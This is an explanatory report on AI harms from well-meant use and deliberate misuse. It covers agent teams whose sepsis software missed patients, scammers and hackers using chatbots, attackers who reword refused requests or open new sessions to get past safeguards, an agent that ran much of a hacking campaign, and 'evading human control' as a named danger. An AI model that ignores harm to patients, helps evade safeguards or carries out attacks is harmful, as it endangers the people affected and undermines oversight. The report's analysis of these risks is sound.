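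Developers also combine agents into teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of one manager and eight programmers, that ran on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between going over budget and missing people who would die.

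The teams' software missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's software did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer who had tested only the news task would have had no warning of the large gap on sepsis.

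Across all five models, software built by single agents caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than software built by teams of agents. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the software. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, and less likely to try to fix it when they noticed that it would miss patients. Among runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap was only about 4 points.

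Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the program and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Simply encouraging agents to go beyond their assigned tasks could be dangerous, as AISI's cybersecurity test showed. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models and deliberately set goals that conflicted, so teams may do better in ordinary projects.

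### When many people use the same system

Pharmacists seldom all make the same mistake at the same time, but if a popular chatbot leaves out the warning about warfarin, it may do so for most of the people who ask. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors than people who worked alone, whose errors were more random. Combining many people's answers partly cancels out random errors but does not remove shared ones.

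A shared system can also make good work more alike. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers generally preferred the stories with AI ideas, but those stories were more alike than the rest. Each writer gained from the help, so the loss of variety is a small example of structural harm. But in Contractor and Reyes's study, the essays students wrote with AI were no more alike than other students' essays, even though a detector flagged much more of their text as AI-generated.

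### Finding harms that nobody intends

Harms from well-meant use are in some ways easier to find than misuse, because researchers can sample ordinary use and the users have no reason to disguise it. By OpenAI's estimate, a random sample of 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users would include about seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If one user in a million were a fraudster, the same sample would almost certainly include none. Researchers can also run experiments on well-meant use. Contractor and Reyes could ask students to write essays with a chatbot, but no ethics board would let them ask people to defraud real victims with one.

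A sample of conversations shows what the chatbot wrote but not what happened to the reader afterwards, and some harms take months to appear. Budzyń and colleagues could measure a decline only because clinics record what doctors find in each colonoscopy. Few offices keep comparable records of how well their staff work without AI, and once everyone uses it, there may be no non-users to compare them with.

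Developers are also unlikely to test for harms from uses they have not noticed, such as companionship. After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year earlier.

Often nobody knows that harm is being done. The three families who answered the fraudster's letter could at least see the missing money on their bank statements. But someone who gets flattering advice about a bad business plan may thank the chatbot for it and blame the market when the business fails. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma doesn't know there was anything to find, and if the patient develops cancer years later, it will be very hard to tell whether the software contributed.

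## How deliberate misuse works, and why requests seldom reveal it

The fraudster who wrote to forty bereaved families used the chatbot for one of the easier parts of his crime. He also had to find the families, post the letters, get into the accounts of the people who replied, and move their money before the banks noticed. In most of the misuse that AI companies have reported, someone likewise uses a model for a few tasks in a larger plan, and those tasks often look ordinary on their own.

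### The anatomy of misuse

A useful description of a misuse covers the actor, the motive, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks a model helps with, and the tasks that remain hard. This is a threat profile, which developers can also write before release to look for risks. In the bereavement fraud, the actor is one man with a printer and the motive is money. The rest might look like this:

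| Task | Help from the chatbot | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the families | Little, since death notices are public | Guessing who has money |
| Write the letter | A great deal | Almost nothing |
| Answer the replies | Some, especially in a foreign language | Staying convincing on the telephone |
| Take the money | Little | Getting past the bank's checks |
| Keep the money | Little | Avoiding the police |

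If a fraudster spends ten hours on each fraud, including one writing the letter, a chatbot that writes it instantly saves him only a tenth of his time. The same help would matter far more to someone who could not write a convincing English letter, because that one task might have kept him from committing fraud. A model's contribution therefore depends on what the actor could already do.

The tasks that remain hard in making and using weapons are mostly physical. Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers had a drug-discovery program look for poisons in 2021. Within hours it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. To hurt anyone, someone would still have had to make one of the substances and spread it. Anderljung and Hazell think screening orders at chemical manufacturers probably matters more than restricting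 the program.

Scammers and propagandists often have difficulty reaching people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements, and an AI chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men who clicked. Human workers later took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men for larger and larger payments. But the scammers found their victims by buying social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf and yachts. OpenAI thinks a scam's success depends a good deal on how it reaches people, however much AI the scammers use. In one propaganda operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them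 were much more popular.

Hackers have also used AI more at some stages of an attack than at others. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, before an attack. Only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they knew enough about to classify, so these percentages may not hold for all the hackers Anthropic banned.

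### Marginal risk

A model can make an existing crime more effective, reduce the effort it takes, or enable people to commit it who could not have done so before. In one press report that Marchal and colleagues collected, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of several colleagues. Criminals have long impersonated colleagues, but a face and voice are more convincing than an email. A model can also reduce the effort without making the crime more effective. In a small 2018 experiment that Anderljung and Hazell describe, a program sent personalised phishing messages on Twitter much faster than a person could, and about the same share of recipients clicked on the links.

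It is harder to tell whether AI brings in new offenders, because a developer who catches a criminal seldom knows what that person would have done without AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI tools would probably enable more states and criminals to break into computers. Guru and colleagues found some support for this. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, according to who the actor seemed to be, how much Claude contributed, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28 out of a possible 1. People with low or moderate skill also asked for help with live break-ins more often in the second half of the year, but some of them may have been experienced criminals attempting harder crimes.

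Marginal risk combines all these effects and subtracts what would have happened anyway. Suppose that fraudsters with existing tools make 1,000 attempts, of which 2% succeed. A new model lets them make 3,000 attempts, of which 5% succeed:

existing tools: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 successes

new model: 3,000 × 0.05 = 150 successes

marginal effect: 150 − 20 = 130 more successes

The rise in attempts alone would have added 40 successes, and the rise in the success rate alone would have added 30. The other 60 occur because both rose together. A researcher who measured only how often the old and new letters fooled people would predict 30 more successes and miss the other 100.

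The result also depends on which tools are counted as already available. If last year's chatbot already allowed 2,000 attempts with a 4% success rate, or 80 successes, the new model adds only 70. Comparing each model with the one before it can hide a large increase that happens in small steps. Five models released in succession might each add 26 successes. Each developer could truthfully call its model's marginal risk small, even though the total number of successful frauds had risen from 20 to 150.

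A full calculation would also subtract the crimes that AI prevents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit them. This estimate is encouraging, but it does not mean that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it causes, because one scammer can message thousands of people, and someone who asks whether a message is a scam is already suspicious and might not have paid.

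### Adversaries look for the worst case

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one in a hundred people who ask about painkillers. Someone who asks once has about a 1% chance of getting dangerous advice, so the average failure rate describes his risk well. Now suppose the chatbot writes a fraudulent letter for one in a hundred people who openly ask for one. A fraudster who gets a refusal can reword his request and try again. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, he would have a 63% chance of getting his letter within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300.

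Real tries are not independent, and this often helps the fraudster. Once he finds wording that works, he can reuse it for every letter and pass it on to his friends. The failure rate for them is then close to 100%, but a tester who repeats last month's random sample of requests may still find a rate of about 1%, because the successful wording is a tiny part of what people could type. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who says that many attackers using older open models find the safeguards easy to overcome, and that if all else fails they open a new session and try again.

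Misusers also change their behaviour after someone catches them or explains how to detect them. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that one scam network had asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which people had begun to treat as a sign of AI writing. Some groups use several companies' models. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without its model despite the refusal.

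Many misusers are less cunning than this. In the dating scam, some workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Another group took great care over the tone of its phishing emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures. A safeguard that an expert could defeat in an afternoon may therefore still stop many people. This is a reason to measure the time, money and skill needed to defeat a safeguard, as well as how often it fails.

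### What observed misuse looks like

After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, Marchal and colleagues had 191 cases of AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024, when chatbots were new. In nearly nine out of ten, people used the tools' ordinary abilities instead of attacking the AI system itself, and most cases required little technical skill. Of the tactics recorded, people used 27% to influence public opinion, 21% to make money from products or services, and 18% to commit fraud.

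Some of the cases weren't openly malicious and didn't break the tools' rules. A few political campaigners, for example, used AI copies of their own voices to address voters in the voters' native languages. Marchal and colleagues worry that this misleads people if the campaign doesn't disclose the use of AI.

Because the cases came from press reports, they overrepresent what journalists notice. A fake recording of a politician makes the news, while a slightly better phishing email usually does not. Incident databases that rely on the press have the same bias. Developers can detect some misuse that no journalist would hear about, but only on their own services.

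Between February 2024, when OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse, and October 2025, it disrupted more than 40 networks. Most were adding AI to work they already did. In the hacking cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given anyone novel abilities. It has an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and it can't observe what the hackers would have managed without ChatGPT. Its later reports also describe familiar crimes. In August 2026 it banned a ring in the Cambodian town of Poipet that ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. That month OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an unusually elaborate operation that seems to have reached relatively few people. It included a self-described expert community and an index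 that made Russia look good.

Hacking has changed more. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts they studied as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their highest-scoring case was a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out large parts of the attacks by itself. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques as the attackers did, but the attackers stood out because they had connected the steps so that the agent could continue without them. Someone checking each technique separately would have had little reason to single them out.

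The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that runs AI agents through an attack and was designed to test an organisation's defences. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. Johnson describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

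AI can make attackers more capable without finding new weaknesses. The fraudsters in the marginal risk calculation also used no new trick, yet they succeeded 130 more times. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC thought the tools increased capability because they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. The agency's assessment may also date quickly. In December it published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

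### When the purpose lies outside the request

Some requests do reveal their purpose. If a student asks for a naked picture of a named classmate, the picture is harmful whatever he plans to do with it, and a model can refuse without knowing anything else. The bereavement letter is harmful only because of who sends it and what happens to the replies, neither of which appears in the text.

Translation is the clearest example. In a scam that OpenAI described in February 2026, criminals posed as law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to other scammers. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their victims. A message asking a client to return a form and pay a fee reads the same whether or not the law firm exists. Some of their other requests were more revealing, such as those for fake bar association membership cards.

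A harmful project can also be made of parts that are each harmless. OpenAI says its models consistently refused openly malicious requests from hackers in the cases it reported in October 2025. The hackers mostly asked for ordinary pieces of code, which they probably combined elsewhere. If someone divides a project between several accounts or companies, nobody who sees only one part can see the whole. But many honest projects look like this too, since programmers constantly ask for small pieces of code without explaining what they are for.

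Criminal organisations also use AI for office work. A scam centre, highly likely to be in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. The people running an influence operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used it to extract usernames, remove links and format data for spreadsheets. These tasks helped the operations run, but the same requests could come from a hotel or a marketing department.

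In some cases even the person doing the work doesn't know its purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives seem to have controlled through an invented identity. The centre recruited people in Latin America to study the Indian diaspora there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these researchers apparently didn't know whom they were working for. If a chatbot had asked one of them what the research was for, she could have given an honest and reassuring answer.

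### Why most alarms would be false

Even when misuse leaves some trace in a request, its rarity makes it hard to find. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of malicious requests while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are malicious and 999,900 are ordinary:

correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false flags: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

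share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

More than 99% of flags therefore fall on people who did nothing wrong. Catching more malicious requests would barely help, because even if the detector caught all 100, less than 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary requests.

If the 2.5 billion messages that people send ChatGPT each day followed the same pattern, the detector would flag about 25 million of them. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than 50,000 people working eight-hour days, and a minute is too short to investigate a fraud.

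The example may also overstate the detector's accuracy. An early OpenAI tool for a different task, recognising AI-written text, caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of other text, according to Anderljung and Hazell. The problem is worse when malicious requests look exactly like ordinary ones. If bank clerks and fraudsters type the same words, a detector that reads only those words can't tell them apart, so to stop 95% of the fraudsters' letters it must also stop 95% of the clerks' letters.

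### Blocking misuse without blocking use

Almost any measure that prevents misuse also gets in the way of some legitimate use. An image generator called DALL-E 2 once refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell call this conflict the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose judging a measure by multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

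targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly flagged) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The measure does more good than harm if the product is greater than 1. For the detector above, there are 100 misuses for every 999,900 legitimate uses, and it is 95 times as likely to flag a misuse as a legitimate use. If a flag completely prevents whatever it flags, the product exceeds 1 only when the average misuse does more than about 105 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. A fraud that costs a family thousands of dollars could easily meet this condition when compared with an ordinary letter that might save a clerk a few minutes.

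But a flag rarely prevents either the misuse or the legitimate use completely. If nine out of ten fraudsters take their request to another model, the average misuse would have to do more than about 1,050 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good for flagging to be justified. The clerk can also write the letter herself, so wrongly refusing her does less harm. Nobody knows most of these numbers well, but the formula helps explain why a clumsy filter might be reasonable for chemical weapons and unreasonable for business letters. The possible harm from a chemical weapon is enormous, and few people have a legitimate need for instructions.

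A developer could reduce this trade-off by judging each account on several requests. Suppose it looks at twenty requests from each account and acts only when the detector flags at least three. If errors on different requests were independent, only about one innocent account in 1,000 would reach three flags, while an account that sent twenty detectable malicious requests almost certainly would. With one malicious account in 10,000, about 9% of the accounts it acted on would be malicious, roughly ten times the share among single flags. But real errors are not independent, because some innocent users, such as someone who teaches computer security, will set off the detector repeatedly.

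Identity checks can help in the teacher's case. Guru and colleagues describe an Anthropic verification programme that lets people who defend computer systems continue with work that also resembles an attacker's. With a check like this, the teacher would have to do some paperwork if she were wrongly flagged, but she wouldn't lose her access. Developers can also use milder responses than a ban, such as recording suspicious requests or limiting how many requests an account can make.

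These measures have drawbacks. Companies must read and keep more of what people write to learn the context of their requests, and some users have good reasons not to show identity papers to a technology company. Criminals can use stolen identities, and the unwitting researchers in Latin America would have passed an identity check under their real names. Anderljung and Hazell recommend keeping some details of detection secret, for the same reason that speed cameras work better when drivers don't know where they are. But this secrecy leaves innocent users who lose their accounts with little idea what to appeal against. None of these measures work on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer.

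Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later in the chain of events, when more facts are available. The families' banks, for example, can see a payment going to an account nobody in the family has used before, which is much better evidence of fraud than a polite letter. For a chemical weapon, though, waiting until the harm has begun would be too late.

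## Why the uses of a general-purpose technology cannot be listed in advance

If waiting for harm to begin would be too late, as it would for a chemical weapon, a developer has to work out beforehand what people might do with its model. There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can do this completely, and they fit into a short argument:

1. What people can use a tool for depends on their other tools, their circumstances and their aims.
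2. Some of a model's abilities stay unknown until somebody asks for them.
3. A model's abilities change after release, through new tools, further training and better prompting.
4. Users and adversaries invent uses that the developer did not think of.

Therefore, no list of uses that a developer makes before release is complete.

A developer could write a complete list by luck, but it would have no way of knowing that the list was complete, which a manager deciding on a release would want to know. The argument covers harmless uses as well as harmful ones, so it doesn't show how much the missing uses matter.

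### The uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) that nobody can list all the uses of even a simple tool. A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door. Someone can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Kauffman argues that the number of uses is indefinite and that they have no natural order like that of the whole numbers, so no procedure could list them all or reliably find a new one.

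Kauffman and Roli (2021) add in *The World Is Not a Theorem* that people cannot deduce one use of an object from another. Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight cannot deduce from this that its corners can crack coconuts. An object can also gain uses without changing. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical circuit in 1265, but people can use the same tool that way today because others have since built the wiring.

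The bereavement letter depends on its surroundings in the same way. It works because newspapers print death notices, banks have bereavement teams, and grieving people expect paperwork. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) treats a possible use as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, and of these three, an AI developer controls only the object.

Kauffman's conclusion about procedures is too strong, however, because things without a natural order can still be listed. A program could print every text of up to 100 letters and spaces, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. The output would include every use that can be described in that length, even uses of tools that nobody has invented. But it would contain about 10<sup>143</sup> texts, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe, and almost all would be gibberish. Even with unlimited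 time to read them, nobody in 1265 could have recognised the line about the electrical circuit as a use.

Bugbee (2007), in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, made a related criticism of an earlier version of the argument. Kauffman had wedged his computer's power cord into a crack in a table so that people who tripped over it would not unplug the computer. He argued that no description of the table would have picked out this use of the crack. Bugbee replied that a long enough description could include the crack's position, which is only a set of numbers, and that the difficulty is in seeing that the crack is relevant to somebody's problem. Bugbee also noted that we can describe what is possible without predicting what will happen. For example, we can know that a drop from a tap will not turn into an elephant without knowing when the tap will next drip.

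This criticism weakens the mathematical claim but leaves a serious problem for AI developers. A developer can describe everything a chatbot could write as the set of all texts up to a certain length. That set always included the bereavement letter, but knowing this would not have helped anyone see what a fraudster could do with the letter.

Kauffman also draws much broader conclusions from his argument, including that physics cannot explain the purposes of living things. In *Stuart Kauffman’s Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, the philosopher van der Merwe objects that Kauffman has not defended the metaphysics these conclusions need. Kauffman's point about screwdrivers does not depend on these broader conclusions.

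A designer could list the uses of some systems. Roli and Kauffman (2020), in *Emergence of Organisms*, accept that this is possible in principle inside a computer simulation, because the programmer has specified every object and how it can interact with the others. A chess program comes close, because the rules fix its legal moves. Roli and Kauffman set aside surprises caused by bugs, which is reasonable in a discussion of evolution but would be unwise in one about security, because attackers look for bugs. A chatbot is different even without bugs, because people use its answers in a world that nobody specified. In *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, Kauffman and three colleagues argue that new products keep creating possibilities for other products, much as the electric motor did for factory designers.

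### Abilities that nobody has asked for

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explained that it is hard to see what a language model can do. Developers could already predict a larger model's overall improvement quite accurately, because its average error in predicting text fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power together.

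Individual abilities were less predictable. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, answered less than 1% of three-digit addition problems correctly. A model with 13 billion parameters answered 8% correctly, and one with 175 billion answered 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

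An ability can also be present for some time before anyone notices it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic, so they could use GPT-3's general abilities through the game. Someone listing the game's uses in advance would probably have included only fantasy role-playing.

Ganguli and colleagues then deliberately looked for an unwelcome ability. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants arrested in Florida and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. After seeing a few examples, the largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program made for this task. Both were unreliable and biased. When the descriptions included race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting another crime was 2.21 times as high for Black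 defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although COMPAS made this error more often than the model did for both groups.

The researchers chose the use of language models to judge defendants partly because they thought nobody should use the models that way. Nobody had built the models to do this. The ability came from general training, and it might have gone unnoticed if the researchers had not thought to look for it.

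### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The addition results started a long argument about whether abilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the trend from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly came from how researchers marked the answers. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting each digit right, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting an answer of *L* digits right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p<sup>L</sup>*. Some invented figures for a four-digit answer come close to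 the results that Ganguli and colleagues reported:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all four right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 53% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 81% |

The figures on the left rise fairly steadily, while those on the right seem to leap. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by re-marking the GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers with partial credit, and the improvement then looked much less sudden. When they added test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which others had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of those reports relied on one of two all-or-nothing ways of marking.

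Partial credit can also mislead. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that a model answering 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring method changes. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured the probability models gave to the right answer on two multiple-choice tests. The models still improved abruptly once their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

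A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe, may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers trained at least 200 small models of each size on simple tasks such as counting, varying the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Near the size at which the ability appeared, each model tended to have either clearly learned the task or clearly not learned it, while the chance of success rose smoothly with size. Developers usually train a very large model only once, so this kind of forecast would at best give them the odds that it gains an unexpected ability.

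For misuse, it may often be right to score a task as all or nothing. Suppose a piece of malware has 100 lines and works only if every line is correct. A model that gets each line right 95% of the time would produce a working program about 0.6% of the time. If the model improved to 99.9% per line, the success rate would rise to about 90%. A skilled hacker could repair the weaker model's mistakes, but a beginner who had always failed with that model might suddenly succeed with the improved one. A developer who had measured the error rate per line could have predicted this.

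### Forecasts need a named ability

Research since 2025 has made some abilities easier to forecast. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated upper limits on test scores, set so that only about 2% of models given the same amount of computing power in initial training would exceed them. They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next few months. On four of six tests, the share of new models that stayed under the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, the limit kept rising with newer models. Zhang and colleagues did not try to predict results for more computing power than the earlier models had used, and they note that a new kind of training could shift any of the limits.

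Signs inside a model can sometimes give earlier warning of a new capability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines a mechanism that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. A precursor typically formed 975 training steps before the mechanism, and when it formed predicted the mechanism's arrival almost perfectly. A rule based on the model's overall error was just as accurate but typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

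Asking an AI model for the forecast has worked less well. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models predicted how the score in a run would develop. Across eight data sources, none of them reliably beat simply repeating the last score. When scores had stopped rising, the models predicted gains that did not occur.

Better forecasting methods will probably improve on these results, but they all start from an ability that somebody has already decided to measure. A developer can plot a curve for addition because it has a set of sums to mark, but it had no curve for bereavement fraud because nobody had thought of testing for it. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, developers can forecast the abilities they test for better than they once feared, but this doesn't help them identify other abilities to test. For tasks nobody has thought to test, they can infer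 at most that a model improving on nearly every known test is probably improving at those tasks too.

### What changes after release

A list of uses also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Some refine the model for particular tasks, and others let it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. With the latter, two people can get quite different abilities from the same weights, depending on how long each lets the model run.

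How much a model gains from refinement after its initial training depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from initial training were already close to the limit on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A tester who examined only the unrefined model would have judged its knowledge roughly correctly but badly underestimated its potential in mathematics. Sometimes a better prompt is enough to improve performance. Berti and colleagues recount how researchers got large models to solve many more mathematical word problems by prompting them to reason step by step.

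New tools can have the same effect. The chatbot in the bereavement fraud wrote the letters but gave little help with finding the families. If someone connects the same model to a web browser and an online printing service, it might read the death notices every morning and post the letters the same day. The fraudster would still have to get past the bank, but he would no longer have to find the families or post the letters himself.

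A developer has reason to test a model again and revise the list of its uses before adding a browser or releasing a new version. But other companies and users also add tools, often without the developer's knowledge.

### People look for new uses

In 1878 Thomas Edison published a list of uses for his new phonograph, including dictation, books for blind people, elocution lessons, music, and the preservation of languages. Much of the list came true, but he did not foresee that about a century later disc jockeys would use the record player as an instrument by pushing records back and forth under the needle. Edison understood his machine well, but he was one man, and millions of people later had record players and time to experiment.

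The developer of a popular chatbot is in a similar position. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users tried something very unusual, there would be 12,000 such attempts a week. Nearly all would be harmless, and many would fail, but no company's safety team could think of them all in advance.

Misuse will tend to move towards whatever a list of anticipated uses leaves out, because adversaries adapt. Fraudsters, for example, switch tricks when a safeguard stops them. Edison did not have this difficulty when he listed uses for the phonograph, since the disc jockeys who later found a new one weren't trying to find something missing from his list.

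### Counting the combinations

People sometimes support the argument with arithmetic. Suppose a model has 100 separate skills, such as translating, writing computer code and imitating a person's style. The number of ways to combine them is:

combinations of three skills: (100 × 99 × 98) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700

combinations of four skills: (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225

A tester who spent ten minutes on each combination and worked 1,700 hours a year would need about 16 years to test every combination of three skills from a set of 100, and about 384 years to test every combination of four. Adding one skill to the set would create another 4,950 combinations of three.

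These numbers are less impressive than they look, partly because they depend on how finely the skills are divided. With 20 broader skills, there would be only 1,140 combinations of three. Most combinations are harmless, such as translating a recipe into rhyming verse. Many also call for much the same safeguard, such as writing a fraudulent letter in French and writing one in Spanish. AI could also do the testing. At ten cents per combination, testing every combination of four would cost about $392,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

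The difficulty of recognising dangerous combinations of skills, which was Bugbee's point about the crack in the table, supports the argument much better than the number of combinations does. Poker has a similar number of possible hands, 2,598,960, but beginners can rank any of them after learning about ten kinds, because the rules define which features of a hand matter. No such rules define which features of a model's abilities matter to a criminal. If one combination of four skills in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be about 392 dangerous ones, and a safety team could probably handle that many if it could recognise them. An automated tester can produce four million results, but it still needs some way to judge which of them could hurt anyone.

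### Seven challenges from a government draft

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) raises similar concerns. "Foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose model." The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published these voluntary guidelines in January 2025 as the second public draft of AI 800-1. Later that month President Trump revoked the executive order behind them, and in June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

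The draft names seven challenges in managing misuse. Some make it hard to list possible misuses, while others make it hard to measure a risk that is already on the list:

| Challenge | Mainly a problem for |
|---|---|
| People can apply the models in fields the developer never considered | Listing |
| The model is only one element of misuse risk | Both |
| Relevant abilities are difficult to predict | Listing |
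| Testers cannot easily imitate malicious people | Measurement |
| Test results may not hold in real situations | Measurement |
| Evaluation may require scarce expertise | Measurement, and sometimes listing |
| Safeguards are brittle, and methods of testing them are new | Measurement |

More money and time would help with most of the measurement problems. A developer that can't judge a chemical risk can hire a chemist, if it knows it needs one. Expertise also helps with listing dangers, since someone who knows no chemistry will think of few chemical ones. Safeguards are brittle partly because adversaries invent new wordings for requests that a model has refused.

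A model is only one element of the risk. This supports the claim that uses depend on circumstances, but it also means that a criminal who discovers an unexpected ability may still be unable to do much with it.

### Listing harms instead of uses

The draft also suggests a way around the argument. Even if the uses are countless, there are far fewer ways to hurt people badly. The executive order named three dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A developer could start from a short list like this without first imagining every request that might lead to one of these harms.

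This approach can work even when nobody knows how the harm would come about. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies didn't need a complete list of plots to do this. Screening orders for dangerous chemicals is just as general, because it doesn't depend on which chatbot the customer used or what he asked it.

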